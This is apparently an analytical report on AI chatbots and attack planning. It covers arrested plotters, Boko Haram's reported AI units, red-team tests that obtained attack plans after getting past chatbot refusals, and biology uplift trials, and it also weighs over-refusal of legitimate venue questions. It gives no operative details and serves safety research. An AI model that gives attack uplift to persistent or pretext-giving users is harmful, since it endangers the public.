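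Some plotters have admitted using a chatbot. French police arrested a 17-year-old student in the Sarthe, in western France, on suspicion of planning terrorist attacks. Euronews (2026) reports that the alleged targets were embassies. OECD's *French Teen Used ChatGPT to Plan Terrorist Attacks* (2025), an entry in a monitor that uses AI to summarise news reports, says he had sought information on explosives. He and his lawyer confirmed that ChatGPT had influenced his radicalisation and his planning. An admission is better evidence than an accusation that a defendant used a chatbot. It is weaker evidence that the chatbot influenced him, because he may hope to seem less responsible by blaming it. The police stopped the student before he could act, so it is unknown whether his plan would have worked.

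The case with the least evidence is from Montreal. In August 2026, Canadian police arrested a minor on suspicion of planning to attack a school. The OECD's *Montreal Minor Arrested for Allegedly Using AI to Plan School Attack* (2026) reports that the arrest followed a tip from the FBI, that the suspect had allegedly posted threats on Telegram, and that he faces strict conditions while the investigation continues. ICCT quotes a police statement that he "is alleged to have used artificial intelligence in the potential planning" of an attack. The police have not published what he asked, so outsiders cannot judge whether the answers would have helped him.

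None of these records shows that an attacker needed a chatbot to go ahead. GNET, the research network cited on the Pirkkala case, came to a similar conclusion about Las Vegas, Pirkkala and a New York case from June 2025. It found no publicly available case in which AI appeared to provide techniques that would have been hard to get by other means. It was also unsure whether at least two of the three attacks counted as terrorism.

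But a plotter may want more than technical information. Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told DW about the "virtual planners" of earlier years, people in conflict zones who used social media to contact would-be attackers abroad and urge them on. Dass does not think chatbots have replaced them, but he sees lone attackers turning to AI for some of the same support.

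This could matter even if the chatbot's information is no better than a website's. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report by the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes two ways future AI might make bomb plots more dangerous. AI might make plotters more skilled, or it might make them harder to detect, for example by reducing their need to contact other people. Companies' records of how people use hosted models could offset the second effect, but in the cases above the records seem to have served mostly as evidence afterwards.

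### The interviews with former Boko Haram members

Most of the known plotters in Europe and North America acted alone or in very small groups. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, instead studied Boko Haram, a large jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria. Its two main factions are Islamic State West Africa Province and a rival known as JAS. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts the deaths in the conflict at about 43,000 since the early 2000s, so the movement was very dangerous long before it had chatbots.

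Juelich published her study, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, in July 2026. The title quotes one of the former commanders. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of both factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Many had been mid-level commanders or technical specialists, according to ADF Magazine, so they were in a position to know. The interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich, 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*).

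The former members named six chatbots that their factions had used: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They described using the chatbots before, during and after operations, for help with weapons, explosives, tactics, security and logistics, and to review what had gone wrong. Some of the questions would have been harmless if anyone else had asked them. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, a report from the news agency AFP, gives the example of fighters asking how to make a motorcycle jump. Other questions were about explosives, and Juelich thinks safeguards should have stopped the chatbots from helping with those. The interviewees said trained users could get around the safeguards.

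Both Boko Haram factions reportedly had dedicated AI units, which ASIS International puts at between five and 20 people each. Ordinary fighters generally had no access, so they passed questions to a commander or to the unit, whose members consulted the chatbots and sent back answers. Foreign jihadists, including some linked to the Islamic State, came to train selected commanders between 2023 and 2025, and about 30 to 50 people attended one session. In *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026), a former commander describes dozens of members in a room watching a big screen.

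Kenney argues that militants pass on practical skill mainly in person. Chatbots may not remove the need for in-person training, because in Nigeria the skill of using them seems to have spread through visits, demonstrations and follow-up advice. Juelich similarly suggests that knowledge of AI now spreads by the same routes as knowledge of weapons, drones and tactics. If so, organisations may get more out of the same model than an isolated person can, because they can have specialists and share what works.

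Former members said AI had helped the faction make more powerful explosives and better coordinate attacks by smaller units. One said the faction had lost 60 out of 200 fighters in an attack and later learned, with the help of AI, that it sometimes made sense to send far fewer. Juelich told AFP that chatbots offered something new compared with the internet and the advice of experienced commanders, because fighters could ask specific questions and get step-by-step instructions.

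There are good reasons to be cautious about these gains. The interviewees were recalling events from months or years earlier, and people easily credit a striking new tool with changes that had several causes. They were also describing themselves and their former comrades, so a former commander might exaggerate how advanced his group was or prefer to attribute his own ideas to a chatbot. The 27 accounts are not independent if several interviewees attended the same training or heard the same stories in camp. People who left an armed group may also differ from those who stayed.

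The study also has no comparison group. To measure uplift, Juelich would have needed similar units that fought in the same period without AI, or at least a record of how the factions' attacks were already changing. The foreign trainers brought their own experience as well as laptops, so if a unit fought better after their visit, the improvement could have come from the chatbot, the trainers, or another year of war. According to HSToday, the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that AI enabled attacks that could not otherwise have happened.

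The report, as quoted by ASIS International, also argues that AI-assisted improvements in recruitment, intelligence gathering, procurement and communication together "enabled complex operations" that no single improvement would have allowed. Small gains could plausibly add up, but it is even harder to credit AI with the combined result than with any one gain, because other people and tools also contributed to each activity.

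The accounts mostly concern 2023 and 2024, though some extend into 2025. AI companies told *The New York Times* that their safeguards had improved significantly since then, a claim ASIS International considers debatable. The models have also become much more capable, so the study doesn't show whether Boko Haram would get more or less help from today's hosted models. It does provide fairly good evidence that a serious armed group thought chatbots were worth spending money on, assigning staff to and training people to use. This investment suggests its leaders found chatbots at least somewhat useful, though leaders sometimes invest in fashionable technology that doesn't help them.

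### More efficient, but not transformed

Several specialists think that AI has so far made terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. CSIS cautions that many claims about AI and terrorism reflect speculative worst cases more than demonstrated use. It expects terrorist organisations to rely on commercial and open-source tools instead of developing their own advanced systems. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin write in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* that AI allows a level of research previously unattainable with ordinary search engines, but they treat the idea that terrorists will use it to develop innovative methods of attack as theoretical.

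Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute about the Islamic State, also see limits to the most alarming predictions. They draw on a theory by the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin about which new technologies violent extremists adopt. Typically these are cheap, easy to get, simple to use, easy to carry and conceal, and available off the shelf. A chatbot on a phone fits this description closely, so the theory would lead us to expect the growing number of cases in which terrorists use one. But the theory doesn't address whether a technology gives extremists expert knowledge, and the mobile phones and rental vans they also adopted did not.

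The sceptics' case fits the public record well. The six attacks and plots above involved explosives, a knife or a planned attack on a school, all familiar long before ChatGPT. Even the former Boko Haram members described conventional uses, although some were open to mass-casualty weapons. Juelich's interviews are evidence against many sceptics' belief that jihadist groups were adopting AI slowly and mostly for propaganda. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that AI has not transformed what such groups can do.

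However, chatbots could make attacks deadlier without bringing about a "transformation". If former members are right that their explosives became more powerful, people may have died as a result, even though the method was an old one. Police and courts also take months or years to release evidence, so most of what is public concerns people who used models that companies have since replaced. The sceptics' evidence supports their account of the past few years, but it is a weaker guide to how the next generation of models will help attackers.

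### What a count of cases cannot show

As chatbots become more popular with everybody, the number of AI-linked cases would rise even if chatbots were no help to attackers. Suppose 100 people plot attacks every year and 20 of them succeed, whatever tools they use. If the share of plotters who use chatbots grows from 5% to 40%, AI-linked plots rise from five to 40 and AI-linked attacks from one to eight, while the total number of attacks stays at 20.

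To find out whether chatbots help, a researcher would also need to know how the other plotters fared. The table continues the invented example with 40 plotters who use chatbots and 60 who do not.

| If chatbots make | Attacks by the 40 users | Attacks by the 60 others |
|---|---|---|
| no difference | 8 (20%) | 12 (20%) |
| success more likely | 8 (20%) | 6 (10%) |
| success less likely | 8 (20%) | 24 (40%) |

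A tracker of AI-linked cases would contain the same 40 plots and eight attacks for every row of the table, because it leaves out the right-hand column. Most of the plotters in that column probably used something else, such as a search engine, a map or a video. Investigators have found search histories on suspects' devices for many years. The total in a tracker of deaths linked to search engines might well be much higher than 70, but few people would conclude that search engines had caused those deaths.

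Even a complete table could mislead, because people who use chatbots may differ from people who don't. For example, the authorities foil a larger share of minors' plots than of adults'. If minors are also more likely to use chatbots, then chatbot users will fail more often, and the table will look like its last row even if the chatbots helped each of them a little.

The effects of bad advice are especially hard to see. A model may give a plotter a confident wrong answer, and he may waste weeks on it, give up, or make a mistake that alerts the police. If he gives up quietly, nobody records the case. If the police arrest him, a tracker may list him as someone AI helped, even though the chatbot's bad advice contributed to his arrest. Chat logs can also make a plot easier to prove in court, so plots involving chatbots may be more likely to become public than plots discussed only with a friend.

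Other gaps make the counts too low. Someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer leaves no record with a company, and few investigators in a war zone go through a dead fighter's chat history. Before Juelich's interviews, outsiders knew little about how Boko Haram used AI, even though by her account the group had been using it for years.

Better records of each plot would help more than a longer list of plots. For every plot, whether or not it involved AI, investigators could record which sources the plotter consulted, whether the information was correct, and whether the plotter acted on it. They could publish the results as totals to avoid repeating dangerous details. Researchers could then compare plotters of similar age and experience who did and did not use a chatbot, although most countries have so few plots that a moderate effect might take years to detect.

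## What do chatbots tell testers who ask for help with an attack?

Police and court records seldom show what a chatbot answered, but testers who pose as attackers can record its answers in full. Three such tests were published in 2026. GAO, the US audit agency, got a feasible attack plan from each of four chatbots. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit watchdog, and the broadcaster CNN got help in about three-quarters of the answers they collected from ten chatbots. Tech Against Terrorism got usable help in about a third of the answers from 27 models. The testers asked in very different ways and had different standards for what counts as help, so their differing results don't necessarily conflict.

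### How the testers asked

Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, asked GAO to look into malicious uses of AI. With advice from experts, GAO chose two scenarios: an attack with explosives that would cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid that would cause economic harm. It then randomly assigned each of the four most-used platforms as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to one of the scenarios.

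The requests set off safeguards in all four tests. Platforms refused, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past these safeguards every time and obtained each plan in under 12 hours. GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Professional investigators may be better at such work than most would-be attackers.

The investigators tested each platform only once and did not disclose which platform produced which plan, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Their four successes in four tests show that a determined tester can get a plan, but not how often. If the chance of success on each platform were only 50%, all four tests would still succeed about one time in 16. The random assignment also doesn't allow a comparison between companies, because the investigators tried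 only one scenario on each platform.

CCDH and CNN made their invented users' intentions obvious. Their researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and took ten chatbots through 18 scenarios in November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They planted clues in the prompts, such as racist remarks and the vocabulary of misogynist forums, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. eWEEK's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals* describes how the conversations moved gradually from grievance and distress towards violence. An attentive adult reading them would probably have been alarmed well before the boy asked for help. The test therefore measured whether chatbots respond properly to an obvious warning, whereas GAO measured whether skilled people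 can get past a chatbot that has already refused.

Tech Against Terrorism published its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark on 1 July 2026. The benchmark consists of almost 2,500 prompts, each asked once with no earlier conversation. A benchmark gives every model the same kind of task, so it is better than the other two designs for comparing models, but it is less representative of a person who wants something and keeps asking.

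| | GAO | CCDH and CNN | Tech Against Terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Investigators who kept trying for up to 12 hours | Researchers posing as 13-year-old boys with violent intentions | Testers who asked each question once |
| What counted as help | A feasible plan for an attack | Advice on places or weapons | Usable help beyond an easy web search |
| Baseline | An estimate of weeks or months without AI | None | What a web search easily finds |
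| Who judged | The agency, with experts and site visits | CCDH and CNN | Tech Against Terrorism |
| Result | 4 of 4 platforms | About 75% of answers | About a third of answers |

### What counted as help

CCDH and CNN set the lowest threshold for what counts as help. AFP's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* quotes the study as counting advice on "locations to target" and "weapons to use". By this standard, eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their answers. Engadget reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of its answers and Meta AI in 97%, and the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* gives 61% for ChatGPT. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time.

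The researchers also found that chatbots tried to talk the user out of violence in 12% of all answers and in 76% of Claude's. If every chatbot gave the same number of answers, the other nine averaged about 5%. For a real teenager in distress, that difference might matter more than whether the chatbot withheld an address. Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases. Encouragement is not dual-use information, and it can't be excused on the grounds that the user could have found the same thing on the web.

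According to the Irish Examiner, OpenAI called the study's methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since strengthened its model's safeguards. Gizmodo thought the findings were limited in scope and statistical rigour, but still striking. The sample was small. Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* reports 720 responses, or 72 for each chatbot if the researchers divided them evenly. If those 72 answers were independent, ChatGPT's 61% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points in either direction. But they came from only 18 scenarios, and answers within one scenario tend to be similar. If answers within each scenario were always identical, the margin would be about 23 points. The sample is therefore large enough to distinguish Perplexity from Claude, but too small to rank the chatbots in the middle reliably.

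"Misleading" is fair only in the sense that readers can easily misunderstand the overall rate, which counts a map that any visitor might use together with advice on weapons. However, a chatbot should arguably withhold even the map from a boy who has just said that he wants to kill people there, and the researchers were testing whether chatbots would do so.

GAO set a much higher standard, requiring a plan to be feasible as a whole. Its investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. ABC News reports that one of these experts was the commander of a big-city bomb squad. The investigators checked only parts that they and experts had first judged safe to check.

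The checks turned up mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one platform had put roads in the wrong places and that, in another case, investigators found a physical obstacle that would have got in the attacker's way. The agency still judged the plans viable. An attacker might correct such mistakes after visiting the site, or might trust the chatbot and fail. Outsiders cannot assess how serious the mistakes were, because the agency redacted the details to prevent misuse.

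The redaction also limited what the companies could say in reply. Anthropic accepted that determined testers can extract harmful material from AI systems. It said it took the finding seriously but could not verify the results. Google said the agency had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it worked to improve safety with each release. ABC News also reports that the agency shared its findings with companies that asked for them.

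Tech Against Terrorism used finer categories. It classed 57% of answers as full refusals and 15% as "hedged compliance", in which the answer opens with a refusal but then supplies the content. A grader who read only the opening sentence would have reported a refusal rate of 72%. About a third of all answers gave usable help, so roughly one in ten neither refused nor added anything to what a web search would find.

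The organisation argues that the severity of the help a model gives matters more than how often it refuses, so a refusal rate is not a safety rating. Suppose one model answers every question about opening hours and refuses every question about making bombs, while another refuses nine out of ten questions of each kind. If testers ask equal numbers of each, the second model has the higher refusal rate, 90% compared with 50%, even though it is the only one that helps anyone make a bomb.

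### Compared with a search engine

GAO found no new information in the plans, but saw a danger in how fast the platforms assembled them, in hours instead of weeks or months. GAO measured the 12 hours, but the weeks or months are its judgement, because it assigned platforms to scenarios rather than people to different tools. To measure the time saved, it would have needed a second team of similar investigators to work on the same scenarios with an ordinary search engine. That team might have taken months, or it might have finished in a few days, since the investigators were professionals working full time.

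Attacks on venues mostly require ordinary facts, so the baseline, meaning what a user could find without a chatbot, could matter more than anything the chatbots said. Without that baseline, the CCDH and CNN figure of 75% measures how chatbots behave towards a user who seems dangerous, but not how much more dangerous the user becomes.

Tech Against Terrorism did compare each answer with what someone could "easily" find by searching, and its figure of one-third is the best of the three as an indication of uplift. The figure still depends on an assessor's opinion, and an assessor who works on terrorism every day knows which words to search for. A beginner might find less, in which case the benchmark understates how much the chatbot helps. The benchmark could also overstate the help, because the assessor may be better than a beginner at seeing how an answer could be useful.

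### Why a chatbot can do well in one test and badly in another

Claude discouraged violence far more often than any other chatbot in the CCDH and CNN test, and Tech Against Terrorism ranked it among the two safest models, with Falcon3. But GAO got a plan from Claude and three other platforms. Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, told AFP that the risk was "entirely preventable" and cited Claude as evidence that the technology to prevent it exists. The GAO result makes his claim hard to accept, though Claude's record suggests that companies can prevent a good deal of casual misuse and that several had not made the effort.

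Persistence probably explains much of the difference. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 80% of the time. A tester who asks once has a 20% chance of an answer. If each attempt were independent, a tester who asked ten times would have a chance of

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89,

or 89%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse it again, and the company may suspend the account in the meantime. But a person who learns from each refusal may also do better than this calculation implies. A moderately high refusal rate in a single-question test is therefore compatible with what happened to all four platforms over 12 hours.

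Results also depend on which weapons testers ask about. In the benchmark, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives and some other kinds of weapon. Two testers could therefore report very different refusal rates for the same model because one asked more about explosives. Developers seem to have trained their models hardest on the most recognisable threats. Low refusal rates may do little damage for knives, which people can use without a chatbot's help, but they are harder to excuse where an attacker would need technical knowledge.

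Tech Against Terrorism calls its result a conservative minimum because it asked single questions, only in English, and covered 26 of the 151 terrorist uses on its list. It is right that persistent users would get more, but models might refuse the untested uses more often or less often than the 26 it chose. The average also includes two models with their safeguards removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests and make the group look more compliant than the products most people use.

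Testing a model may give different results from testing the product built on it. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested the models underlying each other's chatbots, and The Guardian pointed out that companies can add further safety filters when they turn a model into a public product. GAO tested consumer platforms, which would have included any such filters. The filters should have made the platforms harder to misuse than the models alone, so they cannot explain why GAO had the highest success rate.

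Test results can also become outdated. GAO tested in the spring and released its report on 18 November 2026, by which time all four companies said they had improved their models and safeguards. Google likewise said that the model in the CCDH and CNN test no longer powered Gemini. These replies are reasonable, but a newer model is not necessarily safer. Mother Jones (2026) published a reporter's test of ChatGPT from May, after OpenAI had said it had strengthened the safeguards, and the chatbot still gave extensive help with preparing an attack. One reporter's test doesn't show how often the new safeguards fail, but it does show that a company's announcement of an improvement is not a substitute for repeating the test.

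### The purpose a user states

Tech Against Terrorism found that the models' compliance in the benchmark rose from 17% to 42% when testers gave a legitimate purpose for a request, even though the technical content stayed the same. The models had no way to check whether the stated purpose was true.

Tech Against Terrorism treats this as a weakness that developers should fix, and it is one when the person asking is an attacker. But a request's purpose should make some difference. A hospital planner who explains why she is asking about blast injuries has given a good reason to answer her, and a model that ignored it would be less useful without judging requests any better. The models did not comply with 58% of the requests that came with a legitimate purpose. If the stated purpose was true, those were over-refusals, meaning refusals of legitimate requests, and if it was false, the 42% they complied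 with were failures. The text of a response doesn't show whether the purpose was true, so it can't settle whether the model responded correctly.

The invented boys in the CCDH and CNN test announced a bad purpose, which made the right response clear. Few legitimate users have any reason to announce one, so a chatbot can refuse such requests with little effect on anyone else. If a company's chatbot helps anyway, better identity checks would not solve the problem. Passing the test, however, shows only that a chatbot can refuse people who are open about wanting to kill.

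According to the Irish Examiner, OpenAI writes in the published rules for its models that cases in which following instructions could help someone commit violence involve "a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm". OpenAI instructs the model to refuse when a user asks it to facilitate illicit behaviour. This works when the behaviour is plainly illicit, but gives less guidance when only the user's undisclosed intention makes it so.

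### From a harmful answer to harm

Some coverage of these tests confused answering a question about an attack with enabling one. The Irish Examiner wrote that the chatbots "enabled violence three-quarters of the time". They enabled no violence in the test, because the users were researchers who did not intend to act on the answers. Engadget's wording, that the chatbots gave "actionable assistance", is closer to what the study measured.

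A harmful answer leads to harm only if someone who intends an attack receives it, believes it and acts on it. The advice must be correct enough that the attacker can recover from any errors. The attacker also needs the materials for the plan, some competence, and the luck not to attract attention. GAO partly checked whether the advice was correct, using experts and site visits. None of the tests could check the other conditions, and trying to would have been reckless.

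People who intend real harm sometimes fail even with a capable model. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model. Building a missile takes much harder engineering than most attacks on a venue, so we can't infer from this case how often simpler plans would fail.

A harmful answer can still matter even if nothing in it is new or true. It may make a vague idea seem practical, as Ahmed feared when he wrote that a user could move "within minutes" from an impulse to a plan. It might also discourage the user by making the difficulties obvious. The tests can't show whether either effect occurs, because the users were researchers following a fixed script, which could not make them more or less determined. Finding out would require giving a chatbot's help to people who are really considering violence, and no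 responsible researcher could do that.

A refusal does not necessarily prevent an attack, because someone refused by one chatbot can use another, or a search engine. A refusal is most valuable when the chatbot would have supplied something the person could not easily get elsewhere, or when it makes them reconsider.

### Can a chatbot recognise a planning question about a venue?

A single question about a public venue usually gives no sign of a harmful purpose. A parent may ask when a concert ends, and a wheelchair user may ask which entrance has no steps. In response to the CCDH and CNN test, Meta said it was improving its AI's ability to understand context and intent "even when the prompts themselves appear benign". This can help only if the context contains some sign of the user's intent.

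Suppose that people ask chatbots ten million questions about venues in a day, and that ten of those come from people planning attacks. A classifier, a separate program that checks requests, might catch nine of the ten while wrongly flagging only 1% of the innocent questions, or about 100,000. These figures are invented, and a classifier probably couldn't be this accurate when the questions look alike. Even with this accuracy, refusing every flagged question would inconvenience roughly 11,000 people for every attacker it hindered, and the attacker could look up the answer on the venue's website.

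A whole conversation can contain much more evidence than a single question. The invented boys in the CCDH and CNN test had expressed hatred, distress and an interest in violence before they asked about places, and Claude's record suggests that a model can use such evidence. A question about a building deserves a different answer after such a conversation. This approach works best for impulsive or isolated people who confide in a chatbot, as some of the known plotters seem to have done, but a more careful attacker would not provide the evidence.

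A request for a complete plan is also easier to recognise than a request for one fact. GAO's prompts triggered the safeguards on every platform, so the platforms could detect something in their content. This gives companies a modest advantage. If a model helps mainly by assembling public information, a user who wants that help generally has to reveal more of what he is assembling. Someone who asks only for scattered facts reveals little, but he has to do more of the planning himself, as he would with a search engine.

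Even a complete attack plan has legitimate uses. The people responsible for a stadium's security have to think through how someone might attack it, and like an attacker, they may want a model's help because it can bring many facts together quickly. Their requests can be as detailed as an attacker's and cover the same building. To tell the two groups apart, a company would need to know who is asking, and none of the chatbots in these tests could determine that from the text alone.

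## Do models help people carry out biological work?

Unlike the tests in which researchers posed as attackers, studies in biology have directly measured how much models improve what people can do. Most used written tasks, which are cheaper and safer to set than laboratory work. People with models now do much better on these written tasks than people without them, but in the only large laboratory trial so far, they completed the main tasks no more often than people without models.

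Two studies from January 2024 found no statistically significant benefit from using a language model. At RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked small teams to plan a hypothetical biological attack, and compared the plans of teams that had a language model with those of teams that had only the internet. OpenAI gave written tasks about biological threats to 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students. With GPT-4, the experts' accuracy was 0.88 points higher on a ten-point scale, and the students' was 0.25 points higher. Both studies are weak evidence about today's models, which are far stronger, and model refusals also hindered RAND's teams. But OpenAI's figures were an early hint that people who already know a lot may gain more from a model than beginners do.

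### What the models know

Companies usually test the model alone first, because an exam takes hours while a trial with people takes months. The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test mentioned earlier. SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. Each question describes a practical laboratory problem, often with an image, and lists four to ten statements. An answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones.

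Expert virologists average about 22% on this test, partly because an answer counts only if every statement in the question is judged correctly. An expert who judges each of six statements correctly 78% of the time has a 0.78⁶, or about 22%, chance of getting all six right. By the same arithmetic, a model that scores 56% judges about 91% of statements correctly. Models do outperform experts, but the scoring makes the gap look wider.

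The newest models score far above the expert average. SecureBio found that a pre-release OpenAI model scored 52.0%, higher than any of the experts who had taken the test. Anthropic reported 56% for Claude Mythos 5 in its June 2026 system card (the document in which a company describes how it tested a model), and 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 in that model's *System Card* (2026), published in September. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had already scored 57%, so the test now barely distinguishes Anthropic's strongest models. Epoch AI found that on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk, models had moved from mostly below the experts in early 2023 to near the maximum score.

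These scores were more informative when they were low. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that companies could once help rule out a danger by showing that their model did worse than experts.

### Novices with a model, on paper

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models help beginners with biology tasks done on a computer ("in silico"), without any laboratory work. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computing tasks, and most did a single task, either with or without models. Those with models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, for up to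 13 hours on the longest tasks.

Novices using the best models of mid-2025 got just over 17% of these very hard questions right, roughly three and a half times the 5% or so that novices got right without a model. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with a model (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which makes the effect look somewhat larger than the percentages do. The improvement is large, but novices with models still got more than four in five questions wrong.

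On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, which was above the expert average. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no help from a model, so the conditions were not equal. The results do suggest that novices with a model and enough time can answer written questions better than experts working quickly without one.

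The models often did even better on their own. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49%, while novices who could consult it and other models scored 25%. Some novices evidently asked poor questions or overruled good answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. They also could not reliably tell when they were right, and a confident mistake in a laboratory can waste weeks of work. When participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were correct about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for those without.

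Models gave no advantage on one of the eight tests, a long design task in virology. Novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them, a difference well within chance. The researchers had given every participant on this test the key scientific paper, so models may help beginners largely by leading them to the right source. However, an error in the instructions and some refusals make the result of this test less reliable than the others.

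Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. In the detailed results, they describe this group more cautiously, as people who gave no indication of difficulty. The figure comes from what participants wrote about their work, which the researchers analysed partly with language models. It may therefore include people who met a refusal but did not think it worth mentioning, and people whose questions were too ordinary to trigger one. The figure is good evidence that the safeguards of mid-2025 seldom hindered this kind of work, but it does not measure how often they would have stopped someone who asked openly for a weapon. Companies have since added stronger safeguards.

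The sample is also a weakness, because ten people produced all the results on the written tests and some participants had experience in evaluating language models, which most beginners lack. Still, such a large effect on so many different tests is unlikely to be due to chance. By early 2026, little evidence supported the claim that models add nothing to what people can find on the internet, at least for answering questions.

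### Trained scientists with a model, on paper

Anthropic has done more than most companies to test how people perform with its models. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, listed one trial by Anthropic and none by the other six. Anthropic's trial was the two-day planning exercise described earlier, which had only eight to ten people in each group.

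Anthropic's later trials focused on people with doctorates. In a 33-person trial of Mythos Preview, biologists with access to the model averaged 0.64 out of 1 on their written protocols, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, a statistically significant difference. None of the protocols was fully workable, even those written with the model.

To test Mythos 5, Anthropic formed five teams, each with a biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced user of language models, and asked them to develop catastrophic scenarios. The teams reported moderate to high uplift from the model at most stages. Reviewers stress-tested the plans and found critical gaps in every one. The model often produced complicated designs where simpler ones were more likely to work, or presented optimistic plans that it retracted when questioned. The teams rated the model's help themselves, so their ratings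 are weaker evidence than the scores of the 33 biologists.

Another exercise used a defensive problem, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists each spent 16 hours on it with an expert in language models. Three were specialists in plant disease, two of them world-leading, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat every specialist team on scientific quality and feasibility, which Anthropic took to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result is weak evidence for that, because if all six teams had been equally good, generalist teams would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five.

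Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams for Mythos 5.1, and this time the specialists did slightly better. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' submissions from the generalists', and the strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Together, the two exercises support the more modest conclusion that, with a model, a biologist from a neighbouring field can write a plan about as good as a specialist's. Neither exercise included teams without a model. Graders in the earlier exercise estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without one, but nobody measured this.

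### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and longest trial of whether models help people with the physical work of biology. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, with 153 adults who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many would have known the vocabulary.

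An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so a difference in results can be attributed to the models. The group with models could use any of the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they learned their group.

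Over eight weeks, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five harmless tasks, ranging from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells, that together stand in for the work of making a virus. The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Participants had to work out the method and pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

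The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), as did five people with only the internet (6.6%).

| Completion of all three core tasks | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Average forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
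| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) and the subject experts were wrong about both groups. Beginners were much worse at the whole sequence than any of these forecasters had expected, whatever tools the beginners had. METR, where one of the trial's senior authors works, reports that several of the forecasters somewhat lowered their estimates of the risk afterwards.

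The group with models had the higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference in this task was statistically significant. The researchers also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, 21 of which were reached by a larger share of the group with models than of the group without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, describes the results as a positive trend that falls short of statistical significance.

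Small gains at each step of a procedure can compound into a large difference in how many people finish it. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, and a beginner has one attempt at each and a 75% chance of getting it right. The chance of finishing is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. If a model raises the chance of success at each step to 80%, the chance of finishing rises to 11%. An observer could easily overlook a gain of five percentage points per step, yet it nearly doubles the number of people who finish. Participants in the trial could repeat their attempts, so this arithmetic does not describe them exactly, but it explains why the researchers looked beyond the headline result.

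### What "no significant difference" rules out

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. We can safely conclude from a non-significant result that there is no difference only if the study was big enough to detect one. This trial was too small for its main measure because so few people in either group succeeded. If one more person with a model had finished, the two groups would have done equally well.

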